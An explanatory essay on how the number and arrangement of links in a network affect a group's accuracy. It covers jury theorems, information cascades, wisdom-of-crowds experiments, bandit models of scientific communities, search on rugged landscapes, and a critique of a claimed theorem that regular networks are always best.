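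Whether people get stuck depends on whether they already make enough mistakes. Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, gave conditions under which a better practice spreads quickly in any network. If agents follow the logit rule and err at least 5% of the time, and the practice offers a gain of at least 150% over the status quo, it spreads widely in fewer than 80 revision periods on average. The working-paper version defines fast spread as an expected waiting time with an upper limit that does not depend on network size. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, also established an upper limit that holds for any network structure. They note that researchers often do not know a network's exact structure and that people keep forming and cutting links.

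These results do not contradict Montanari and Saberi, whose formula describes agents who rarely err. If mismatched neighbours earn nothing, a gain of 150% corresponds to θ = 2/7 (about 0.29), so the robots' task is close to the required advantage. The robots differ in their error rates. At β = 5, a robot with only idle neighbours starts work 4.7% of the time on the ring, but only about four times in ten trillion on the complete network, because its payoffs there add up over 19 links. The dense network is slow because its links make the robots too reliable at matching the majority. Both ceilings also apply to the time a practice takes to reach a given share of the population, a weaker standard than having everyone play the correct action at once.

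Getting stuck on the wrong action also depends on agents having only two actions. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ghaderi and Srikant, 2012) studies a coordination game in which each agent holds an opinion anywhere between 0 and 1, and its payoff falls as the squared distance to its neighbours' opinions grows. An agent's best response is therefore to move to its neighbours' average. In this game the complete network converges faster than the ring. Its convergence time does not grow with the number of agents, whereas the ring's grows with the square of that number, so a ring of 40 takes about four times as long as a ring of 20.

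Ghaderi and Srikant note that this is the opposite of Ellison's result. When agents choose between two actions, each ignores dissenting neighbours until their share passes a threshold, and on a dense network that takes many dissenters. An agent with a continuous opinion moves a little in response to every neighbour, so change can spread without a group of dissenters forming first. The agents settle quickly, but on an average of their initial opinions, weighted by degree, that may be far from the truth.

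## The classical wisdom of crowds and the case that links spoil it

The classical account of the wisdom of crowds relies on people who judge separately, without links, and so make different mistakes. Many of its advocates warn against letting people influence one another.

### Judgments made separately

The oldest result concerns votes. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his conclusion in modern form: as the number of voters grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1. (The number must be odd, to avoid ties.) For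 n voters,

probability of a correct majority = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k voters who are right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. In a large group the share of correct votes is nearly always close to 60%, so it seldom drops below half. The same arithmetic punishes voters who are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

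The best-known data come from Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907), which analysed 787 guesses of how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, entered in a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of 9 pounds, or 0.8%. The mean was even closer, at 1,197 pounds, according to the blog post *vox populi* (2011). Most individuals were much less accurate. In Galton's table, a quarter of the guesses are at or below 1,162 pounds and another quarter are at or above 1,236, so half of the competitors missed by at least 36 pounds. Only about one in ten came as close as the middle guess.

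Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most entrants in competitions like the one Galton studied were probably butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle and judged the meat on live animals as part of their job. If so, Galton's crowd was accurate because it pooled a great deal of private knowledge, and pooling would not have helped a crowd that had none.

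### Errors that people share

How much a crowd gains from pooling depends on how far its errors are correlated. Suppose that n estimates are right on average, that each has variance σ², and that any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0 this is σ²/n, and it shrinks towards zero as people join. With any positive ρ it never falls below ρσ². A crowd of any size is then worth at most 1/ρ independent estimates:

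| Estimates | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If any two people's estimates have a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a single pair, 100 estimates are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Another 900 people add the equivalent of less than one independent estimate.

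People's errors can be correlated even without links between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to common causes, such as the same witness reports, the same language or the same noisy room. Suppose the evidence in a court is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%, and each juror is right 70% of the time when it is sound but only 20% of the time when it is misleading. Each juror is then right 60% of the time overall, as in the earlier example, but a majority of 101 is right only 80% of the time instead of 98%, because nearly every large jury gets the misleading cases wrong. Keeping the jurors apart would not help. The encyclopedia concludes that huge groups are not infallible, and that the defensible part of Condorcet's result is the claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

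### Watching others choose

In this literature, links do the most damage when people can see others' choices but not the information behind them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people deciding one after another whether to adopt something new. Adopting is initially as likely to be right as wrong. Each person sees all the earlier decisions and has a private clue that is correct with probability p. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in the same year, and the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) treats the two as the start of the field.

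Let p be 0.6, and suppose that the first two people adopt. The first must have had a favourable clue. The second probably did too, but may have had an unfavourable clue, judged the evidence evenly balanced and tossed a coin. Now the third person gets an unfavourable clue. By Bayes' rule, adopting still has a 53% chance of being right, so the third person adopts anyway. The fourth realises that the third would have adopted whatever the clue, so learns nothing from that decision and faces the same calculation, as does everyone after that. This is called an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own clues and so never pass them on to anyone else.

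A cascade has begun after two people with probability 76%, and after ten people it is practically certain. The probability that it is a correct one approaches

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

which is 63% at p = 0.6. The other 37% of queues settle on the wrong choice, however long they are. If 101 people with the same clues voted without seeing one another, their majority would be right 98% of the time. Watching others raises a person's own chance of being right from 60% to 63%, at the cost of nearly everything that the group could have learned.

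The harm comes from seeing only others' decisions, not from observation itself. Bikhchandani and his co-authors also consider a queue in which people see earlier clues instead of earlier decisions. In that queue, a long enough run of contrary clues always changes the group's choice, because later people can still see every clue. Removing some links would help as well. If the first 101 people had to choose without seeing one another, anyone who then saw all their choices could be right about 98% of the time, but the early people would lose their own small gain from watching others. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, found a related advantage of sparse links among simulated scientists.

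### Twelve students in Zurich, forty strangers online

A queue is an extreme case because nobody in it can revise their answer. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) studied milder influence among people who could. The laboratory experiment divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between rounds they saw their group's average on two of the questions, all 12 individual estimates on two others, and nothing on the remaining two. In every round they earned money for being close to the truth, but not for agreeing with one another.

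The arithmetic mean did badly even without influence, because a few guesses were enormous. On the murder question the first guesses averaged 838, and the truth was 198. The geometric mean, which gives huge values less weight, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithms of the estimates, and on that scale they reported three effects:

- Estimates converged when students saw what others had answered, but the group's error did not fall significantly.
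- The truth moved towards the edge of the range of answers. To be sure of enclosing it, an observer had to include about one more estimate on each side than in the groups without influence.
- Students became more confident, although the group had not become more accurate.

"Undermine" overstates this result. The group's error did not rise, and it fell slightly where students saw the average. But the group became less useful to an outsider who reads close agreement as a sign of accuracy. That matters because a committee whose members all say roughly the same thing looks more trustworthy than it is.

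An identity that Lorenz and colleagues quote makes it easier to see what convergence costs. With all errors squared,

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

where diversity is the variance of the estimates. If the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125, their average is 105. The group's error is 25, the average individual error is 375 and the diversity is 350. Suppose they now compare notes and all settle on 105. Diversity drops to zero and the group's error is still 25, but each of the three is now off by 5 instead of by 10, 20 or 25. Losing diversity harms the average only if the average itself moves away from the truth.

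In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola responded to the Zurich study with an experiment on 1,360 people. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes it in full. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the share of people in a photograph who wore hats. Each answered three times and, in the network conditions, saw their neighbours' average answer between rounds. The experiment had 13 decentralised networks of 40 people, in which everyone had the same number of links, and 13 centralised ones, in which one randomly chosen person had far more links than the others. Eight control groups of 40 revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

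| Change from first to third answer | Decentralised | Centralised | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimates | 43% smaller | 42% smaller | 3% smaller |
| Error of the group's mean | 10% smaller | no reliable change | no significant change |
| Error of the group's median | 12% smaller | no reliable change | no significant change |

Individuals in the decentralised networks cut their errors by 23%, compared with 3% in the control groups. Links reduced diversity, as in Zurich, but the crowd still became more accurate.

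The explanation rests on a simple model of averaging, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974:

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × neighbours' average

If everybody puts the same weight α on their own estimate and has the same number of links, the group's mean never changes, because each person's estimate carries equal weight in every round. People converge on that mean, so individual estimates improve but the crowd's does not. For the mean to improve, accurate people must put more weight on their own estimates than inaccurate people do. In a regular network, a person's weight in the final consensus is proportional to 1/(1 − α), so someone who gives neighbours 20% of the weight counts twice as much as someone who gives them 40%. Becker and his co-authors found that people with larger initial errors did make larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.41, or 0.25 after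 controlling for how far they started from their neighbours. Groups in which this pattern was stronger also improved more.

In the centralised networks, the outcome depended on the central person's first estimate. When that estimate was on the side that would pull the group towards the truth, the error of the mean fell by 43%, and when it was on the other side, the error rose by 19%. The model also predicts this dependence, because the centre of a star of 40 people with equal α ends up with half of the total weight. Golub and Jackson proved in 2010 that averaging in ever larger groups leads to the truth only if no single member keeps a noticeable share of the influence. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) likewise warns of decisions driven by a few influential agents.

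Uneven links can mislead people before they revise any opinions. *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) shows in a model that the pattern of links alone can distort what people believe about their group, and that averaging everyone's perception does not remove the distortion. Suppose four people form a star, with three linked only to the central member, and only the central member holds some view. The other three each perceive 100% support among their neighbours, while the central member perceives none. Their average perception is 75% support, but the true figure is 25%. In a regular network, where everyone has the same number of links, the average perception is exactly right because every member appears in the same number of neighbourhoods of the same size.

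In Becker's simulations, density and average degree had no effect on these results. He also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement as small as the model predicts, and notes that Farrell's reanalysis found that the Zurich students had individually become more accurate. The results of the two experiments are therefore closer than the papers' titles suggest. Neither experiment shows much about the effect of adding links one at a time. Lorenz and colleagues compared groups in which everybody saw everybody else's estimates with groups in which nobody saw any, and Becker and his co-authors compared networks with evenly distributed links with networks whose links were unevenly distributed.

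An improvement of 10% is also small compared with the initial error. Before any contact, the mean of a decentralised group missed the truth by 0.69 standard deviations of the individual estimates. The mean of forty independent, unbiased estimates would miss by about 0.13 on average. Most of the error was therefore a bias that these strangers shared before they saw one another's answers, and no averaging scheme could have removed it.

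### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In Woon's *Getting it right* (2025), small groups voted on whether politically relevant statements were true. Talking first made groups more accurate on statements that individuals were likely to get wrong, and less accurate on those that individuals were likely to get right. Condorcet's arithmetic makes this plausible. When most people are right, separate votes already work well and talking can only disturb them, but when most are wrong, separate votes make the group's error nearly certain. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), an earlier paper on numerical estimates, similarly calls the question of whether influence is good or bad for a crowd ill-defined, because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is to begin with.

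How people use the contact also matters. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, compared two ways for a small group to agree on an estimate. Groups that split the problem into smaller quantities, estimated those and combined the results were consistently more accurate than groups that shared their initial guesses and averaged them. In another experiment, as ScienceAlert describes it, everyone used the splitting method, half of them alone and half in groups, and the groups still did better, so the gain did not come from the method alone.

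This line of work began with the finding that averaging the answers of several small discussion groups can be more accurate than averaging those of a large crowd of separate individuals. In network terms, there are many links within each group and none between groups. Members can correct one another, while the groups' errors stay independent enough to cancel out.

Dietrich and Spiekermann reach a similar conclusion with a theoretical model in *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* (2025). In their model, discussion before a vote usually makes the majority more accurate, because it spreads evidence that only a few people held and lets people combine pieces of evidence that mean little on their own. They identify four exceptions, in each of which discussion harms accuracy by making the group overcount widely shared evidence.

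*Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (2026) casts doubt on the averaging model itself. It reanalyses two online experiments with 719 and 702 people, who worked in groups of 12 and judged the correlation in 20 scatter plots, sometimes after seeing the answers of up to three others. It concludes that people move towards opinions that several others share rather than towards the average of what they see. If that holds generally, a cluster of neighbours with the same wrong answer influences people more than DeGroot's rule implies. People would then behave somewhat more like the robots in the stag hunt, which respond to how many of their neighbours take an action.

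### Two effects with one name

The robots differ from Galton's competitors and Condorcet's voters in almost every other respect:

| | Classical wisdom of crowds | Coordination on a network |
|---|---|---|
| What members know | Private evidence about a fact | The payoffs, which are the same for all, and their neighbours' current actions |
| What makes an answer correct | A fact outside the group | The payoffs, through whether θ is below or above 1/2 |
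| Why members err | Incomplete or misleading evidence | Random mistakes in choosing |
| When the group succeeds | The average or the majority is right | Every agent is right at once |
| What happens without links | Errors cancel out best if they are independent | Each agent flips a coin |
| What more members do | Raise accuracy | Lower success, unless links per agent increase too |

Becker considers the payoffs one of the most fundamental differences. The accuracy of a guess about an ox doesn't depend on anyone else's guess, but the payoff of an action in a coordination game depends on what others do, and the task has no meaning for someone acting alone. In the robots' game, an agent with no links earns nothing from either action, so logit choice gives each action a probability of one half. A majority vote among 101 such agents has no knowledge to draw on.

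The correlation that links create also matters differently depending on the standard of success, helping when everyone must be right at once but hurting when the group decides by majority vote. When the three robots from earlier are linked in a triangle, with θ = 0.3 and β = 2, each is right 85% of the time. All three are right together 74% of the time, compared with 61% if their errors were independent, because linked robots tend to be right at the same moments. But their majority is right only 87% of the time, compared with 94% for three independent robots with the same individual accuracy.

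Even so, the third link helps by either standard in this example. The majority is right 76% of the time on the path and 87% of the time in the triangle, because the link improves each robot's accuracy enough to outweigh the added correlation. The name is apt to this extent, since in both settings a group can be much more reliable than its members would be on their own. The settings differ in that many votes are counted once in Condorcet's majority, while each robot counts its neighbours' actions every time it revises.

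The name "wisdom of crowds" is misleading when applied to network links, because Condorcet's theorem predicts that adding voters helps, not that adding links does. Links between voters can break the independence the theorem relies on. In 2023 Zhang and Vasconcelos called their result only "somewhat related" to the wisdom of crowds, which they described as an optimal group decision that emerges from individuals who act independently. In 2024 they wrote that more connectivity improves accuracy "as predicted by" the wisdom of crowds.

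It also suggests that the group learns something, although every agent in the model of Wang and colleagues knows θ from the start. Links help the agents act together on that knowledge. An agent who wanted only to name the correct action could compare θ with 1/2 and ignore everyone else.

The difference affects how easily a stuck group can change course. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that a cascade is fragile because it rests on very little evidence. In the queue with p = 0.6, a single public clue no more accurate than anyone's private one is enough to break the cascade, even after a thousand people have joined, because choices after the second revealed no new information. They contrast this with conformity that arises because people gain by matching others, which becomes more robust the longer it lasts. The 20 idle robots on the complete network are stuck for this second reason. Telling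 them that full work is better for them would change nothing, because they already have that information and none of them gains by starting until six others are working.

Links also don't protect a team against an error that all its members share about the task. Suppose the true θ is 0.3 but a faulty sensor gives all three robots a reading of 0.7. They choose as if holding back were correct, and the theorem applies with θ = 0.7 rather than 0.3. Adding the third link raises the probability that all three are idle from 49% to 74% and lowers the probability that all three work from 10% to 7%.

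## The case that sparse networks explore better

Doctors comparing two treatments do not know which one works better and can find out only by using them, whereas the robots in the coordination game know how hard their task is. Some economists and philosophers of science argue that links can harm a group in the doctors' position. If everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck with the better treatment can lead the whole group to drop it, and they then get no new evidence about it that could change their minds.

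### Two treatments and a run of bad luck

Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, developed the framework behind most of this work, and Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, applied it to scientists. The agents face a two-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, in which they choose again and again between two options with uncertain payoffs. Zollman's version has these steps:

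- Everybody knows how often the old treatment works. The new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and nobody knows which.
- Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
- In every round, doctors whose belief is above one half give the new treatment to a batch of patients, and the others give the old one.
- All doctors see their own results and their neighbours' results, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

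Suppose the new treatment is better. The group succeeds once every doctor is more than 99.99% sure of that. It fails once every doctor uses the old treatment, because results from the old treatment provide no evidence about the new one, so nobody will ever have a reason to try the new one again.

Zollman gives an example with four doctors who all see one another's results. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so two of them try it. Both get a disappointing result, which has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. After two of them, even the most optimistic doctor's belief has dropped from 66% to 46%, and all four use the old treatment from then on. If the new treatment is better, the chance of two disappointing results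 is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic doctor had seen only one of the results, that doctor's belief would still have been 56%, and the testing would have continued.

Bala and Goyal proved that all agents in a connected society get the same payoff in the long run, so if the options have different payoffs, everyone settles on the same one, though not necessarily the better one. On an infinitely long line, where agents see only the neighbours on either side, the group is certain to find the better option under mild assumptions about initial beliefs. Adding a "royal family", a few agents whom everyone can see, removes that guarantee because the family's unlucky results can mislead everyone at once.

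### How much accuracy sharing costs

The cost is easy to calculate for a complete network if each batch of results moves beliefs only a little. Take a single doctor whose belief p is above one half. That belief eventually either sinks to one half, at which point the doctor stops testing, or rises to near certainty. A Bayesian's expected future belief equals the present one, so if q is the probability of stopping,

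p = q × ½ + (1 − q) × 1, which gives q = 2(1 − p)

At the moment of stopping, the new treatment is as likely to be better as worse, so half of all stops are mistakes. They have a total probability of 1 − p, and the new treatment is better with probability p, so

probability of dropping a treatment that is better = (1 − p)/p

A doctor who starts at 0.66 drops it 52% of the time, and one who starts at 0.99 drops it 1% of the time.

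On a complete network, all the doctors see the same results and their beliefs rise and fall together. The most optimistic doctor is the last to stop, so the group fails with the probability that the formula gives for that one doctor, however many others help to collect the evidence. Without links, the better treatment disappears only if every doctor separately has enough bad luck. Averaging over random initial beliefs gives these figures:

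| Doctors | Complete network: all adopt the better treatment | No links: at least one doctor keeps using it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 67% |
| 6 | 81% | 89% |
| 10 | 89% | 97% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Cutting every link would still be a poor policy. An isolated doctor ends up with the better treatment only 31% of the time, because isolated doctors never hear about each other's successes. In a sparse but connected network, unlucky results spread slowly, and one doctor who persists with the better treatment can eventually convince the rest.

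Zollman's simulations fit this account. He ran each network 10,000 times and found that the ring succeeded more often than the complete network at every size from four to ten doctors. (With three doctors, the two networks are the same.) For six doctors, he tested every possible connected network. Success rates ranged from just over 80% to just under 90%, and the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than 1,200. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that are present, with less dense networks succeeding more often. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the group. The five fastest networks were complete or missing at most three links.

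Zollman also compared the complete network of six doctors with the most reliable six-doctor network. After disappointing results, four times as many doctors changed treatment on the complete network as on the other. The last doctor still using the new treatment was also almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round on the complete network, because the shared evidence had already pulled that doctor's belief closer to one half. He concluded that groups face a trade-off between reliability and speed.

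### A narrow range of hard problems

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with different numbers. In the original setting, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each doctor treats 1,000 patients per round. The difference is so small that, by chance, about 46% of batches given the new treatment have fewer than 500 successes and therefore count against it. If the new treatment works 52.5% of the time, only about 5% of batches do.

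With ten doctors, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring's lead over the complete network was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The lead also shrank with larger groups and grew with smaller batches. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network succeeded 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977. The complete network never came out ahead in these simulations, so Zollman was right about the direction of the effect, but he had also written that the networks ranked the same for any parameter settings.

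With the original numbers, a wrong consensus also does little harm, because a treatment that works 50.1% of the time helps only one more patient in a thousand than one that works 50% of the time. Sparse links are more useful where evidence is scarce and the difference between treatments matters, as with a rare disease for which each doctor sees a handful of cases. Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues think it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They prefer stubborn or exploratory researchers who keep testing both options, or stricter standards for how much evidence a conclusion needs.

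Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now accepts that a variety of approaches has little value when a problem is easy. He adds that slower agreement is a serious drawback of sparse networks, and that whether it is worth accepting depends on the problem. He still considers it a consistent finding that variety helps on hard problems, whether the variety comes from sparse links or from the individuals themselves.

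### Learners who succeed alone and fail together

Zollman's doctors never use a treatment that they think is worse. More careful learners occasionally try the option that looks worse, but less often as they learn more. Whether they keep experimenting depends on how quickly the rate falls. A learner who tries that option with probability 1/n in round n will keep trying it forever, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. With probability 1/n², the expected total number of trials is only about 1.6, so a few unlucky results can leave the learner with the worse option for good.

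Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010), in *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink*, proved that links can move a learner from the first kind of case into the second. They studied learning rules that are certain to lead an agent learning alone to the best option in the long run. With some of these rules, a connected group can fail to find that option even if every member uses the same rule. How often an agent experiments depends on how much evidence it has seen, including evidence from neighbours, so a schedule that reduces experimentation slowly enough for one learner can reduce it too fast for a group.

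Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also proved the reverse, that some groups are certain to succeed although every member would risk failure alone. Suppose one doctor favours treatment A and another favours treatment B. Working alone, each would retry the favourite from time to time but might wrongly abandon the other treatment after a few poor results. Together, they keep testing both. These theorems concern the limit of infinite time and do not rank sparse and dense networks. They do show that how well a rule works for individuals is no evidence of how well it works for groups.

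In these models agents follow fixed rules and do not consider whether a neighbour might do the testing for them. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) models agents who look ahead and take this into account. Each experiment takes effort, agents see one another's successes, and a single success proves that a new technology is good. Suppose that an agent working alone starts out 50% sure that the technology is good and gives up when that falls to 20%. The agent then fails to discover a good technology 25% of the time. On a complete network, the agents together do only as much testing as one agent would do alone, so a thousand of them also miss a good technology 25% of the time, though they finish testing sooner.

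When agents are linked in a line, they learn little from others and test more themselves. Collectively they are certain to learn the truth, but information spreads slowly. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that in large random networks the total amount of information falls as the number of links per agent rises, while the agents' welfare is highest at an intermediate density. In the best networks, each agent has many neighbours, but those neighbours are a tiny fraction of the population. A designer who wants good outcomes soon would therefore add links to a very sparse network but stop well before it is complete.

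### Searching for a good solution among many

Bandit models offer two options, but an engineering design or a research plan consists of many choices that depend on one another. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses a common way to model such problems, in which a plan d is a list of N yes-or-no decisions and its value is

f(d) = (1/N) × Σ φᵢ(decision i, K other decisions)

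Each term φᵢ is the contribution of one decision, and that contribution also depends on K of the other decisions. If K is 0, an agent can improve each decision separately. As K grows, the landscape of values becomes rugged, with many peaks where changing any one decision lowers the value, although higher peaks exist elsewhere.

Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, placed simulated agents on such landscapes. Each agent copied its best-performing neighbour if that neighbour was doing better. Otherwise, it tried one random change and kept it if it helped. On rugged landscapes, densely linked groups were ahead early on, but sparsely linked ones eventually found better solutions. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) summarises their explanation that groups with fewer links preserve more diversity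 in what they explore.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a plan has two decisions, with these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| No, no | 0.6 |
| No, yes | 0.3 |
| Yes, no | 0.4 |
| Yes, yes | 1.0 |

Ann starts with "no, no", Ben with "no, yes" and Cem with "yes, no". If all three see one another, Ben and Cem copy Ann at once. Nobody can then improve by changing a single decision, so the group stays at 0.6 permanently. If instead Ben sees both the others but Ann and Cem don't see each other, Ben still copies Ann. Cem sees only Ben's 0.3, so he tries a change of his own. Half the time this takes him to "yes, yes", which Ben and then Ann copy. Removing the link between Ann and Cem therefore raises the group's chance of finding the best plan from zero to one half.

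Experiments with people have given conflicting results. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 searched a map for the best place to drill for oil. Efficient networks, in which information takes few steps to get from one person to another, did better, even though the landscape was of a kind that should have favoured inefficient ones. Mason and Watts traced this to the players' own decisions about when to explore, which simple copying rules don't capture. But everybody in these games had three neighbours, so the efficient networks had shorter paths but no more links. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that fast communication is harmful, but doesn't show what adding links would have done.

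*Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports the opposite result from 16 data science competitions. In every trial, groups with inefficient networks did better than those with efficient ones, on both their best solution and the average across members. An earlier experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone also found that less connected groups did better on harder searches, as Rosenstock and colleagues note. Zollman's 2025 review lists Mason and Watts's experiment among those in which limiting information sometimes helps, but their main finding was the reverse.

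The disagreement may arise because people learn from one another in different ways. In simulations, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that inefficient networks do better if agents copy the best performer they can see, and that efficient networks do better if agents copy the most common solution among their contacts. A lucky early find spreads at once when agents copy the best performer, but when they copy the most common solution, it has to become common before many adopt it, which leaves the group time to look further. The robots in the stag hunt are closer to copying the most common solution, since they respond to how many neighbours take an action and not to how well any particular neighbour is doing.

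*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models links that people can use to collaborate as well as copy. Its agents can copy a better solution or combine their different skills to reach solutions that none of them could reach alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of agents working separately. Inefficient networks led to better outcomes when groups mostly copied, while highly connected networks did so when groups mostly collaborated. Lazer and Friedman's result therefore seems to depend more on copying than on links as such, and it should weaken wherever people use their contacts for something else.

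### Exploration that ends and mistakes that do not

In both the bandit model and the search model, a group can permanently stop exploring. Once all the doctors use the old treatment, or Ann, Ben and Cem all hold the same second-best plan, they never change again under the model's rules. The robots, however, keep making mistakes as long as β is finite, so any wrong consensus among them eventually breaks up, and the link-addition theorem depends on this.

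More links can also help doctors who never stop experimenting, if they experiment often enough. Rosenstock and colleagues describe simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which each of eight agents takes the option with the best record so far, except that with a fixed probability it tries the other one. Agents in the ring earned more on average than agents in the complete network when this probability was low, and less when it was high. In their own runs, Rosenstock and colleagues used 5% as the low rate and 35% as the high one, and again found that both effects faded as the better option became easier to recognise. If agents test both options often enough, a run of bad luck can't stop them from gathering evidence about the better one, and links spread that evidence faster.

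Agents who experiment 35% of the time spend much of their effort on an option they believe is worse. Zollman calls exploration a public good because the explorer bears this loss while everyone who sees the result benefits, so individuals left to themselves may explore too little. The robots' mistakes benefit their group in the same way, though the robots don't choose to make them.

The robots can lose this protection if a designer makes them more reliable over time by raising β. By a classical theorem about annealing, the group is certain to end up on the correct action only if β rises slowly enough. After t revisions, β may be at most ln(t)/B, where B is the barrier between the wrong consensus and the correct one. For the 20 robots, B is 0.6 on the ring and 19.2 on the complete network, so β can reach 5 after about 20 revisions on the ring but only after about 5 × 10⁴¹ on the complete network.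 If β keeps rising in proportion to ln(t) but faster than this limit, the robots may stay idle forever, like Mayo-Wilson's learners who stop experimenting too soon.

Even at a fixed β, exploration that never ends in theory can end in practice. When 20 idle robots are on the complete network at β = 5, a robot tries the joint task only once in trillions of revisions. Over any period we are likely to observe, it behaves just like a doctor in Zollman's model who has given up the better treatment. Links suppress exploration among the robots by raising what a robot loses when it departs from the majority, and among the doctors by giving everyone the same evidence.

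## Number of links or how evenly they are spread

The link-addition theorem compares a network only with itself plus a link, so a network with more links can still be less accurate than a different one with fewer. For example, when θ = 0.3 and β = 5, five robots on a ring, which has five links, all work together 99.5% of the time. If four of the robots are instead all linked to one another and the fifth is linked to just one of them, the network has seven links, but all five work together only 97.1% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover this pair, because adding links to the ring can't leave any robot with only one link.

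The fifth robot, attached to the ring by a single link, causes nearly all the failures. When its only partner is working, it loses just 0.7 by staying idle, so it stays idle 2.9% of the time. A robot on the ring with two working neighbours loses 1.4 by staying idle and does so only 0.09% of the time. The group fails whenever the fifth robot errs, even though the other four almost never do. Giving the fifth robot a second link raises the group's success rate to 99.9%.

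If agents are reliable and most failures consist of a single agent's mistake, then for θ below 1/2

probability of failure ≈ Σ exp(−β(1 − θ)dᵢ)

where dᵢ is agent i's degree. Each term falls exponentially as the degree rises, so taking a link from a poorly linked agent does more harm than giving it to a well-linked one does good. For a fixed number of links, this sum is smallest when all degrees are equal.

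### Are regular networks best?

Zhang and Vasconcelos made a much broader claim in 2024. According to their theorem, at every β, a regular network has a higher success probability than any irregular network with the same numbers of agents and links. They illustrated it with 20 agents, 100 links and a cost per link equivalent to θ = 0.45. The regular network did better than all 100 random networks they generated.

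The proof has a gap. The correct joint choice has the same weight, exp(βΦ), on both networks, because that weight depends only on the number of links. The network with the smaller Z, the sum of all the weights, is therefore more accurate. Zhang and Vasconcelos show that Φ has the same average on both networks and varies less on the regular one. Their conclusion that Z is smaller there doesn't follow, because a sum of exponentials depends heavily on its few largest terms, which the variance doesn't determine. For example, the numbers 0, 0, 0, 4 have the same sum as −3, 2, 2, 3 and a smaller variance, but their exponentials add up to 57.6, compared with 34.9 for the second set.

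The theorem itself is false too. Take 18 robots with β = 2 and θ = 0.49, a task for which working is only just correct, and give them 72 links in two ways:

- Two teams of nine have every internal link except one each. Two links between the teams replace the missing ones, so every robot has exactly eight links.
- Six robots each have links to all of the other twelve, and there are no other links. The six have twelve links each and the twelve have six.

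The regular network succeeds 89% of the time and the irregular one 92%. In the regular network, one whole team works while the other stays idle about 6% of the time, because only two links connect the teams. A bottleneck like this can do more harm than an uneven spread of links.

This doesn't settle whether the best network is always regular. The same 18 robots succeed 94% of the time on a different regular network, where each robot is linked to eight members of the other team and to no one on its own team. So even among regular networks, the number of links per robot doesn't by itself determine success.

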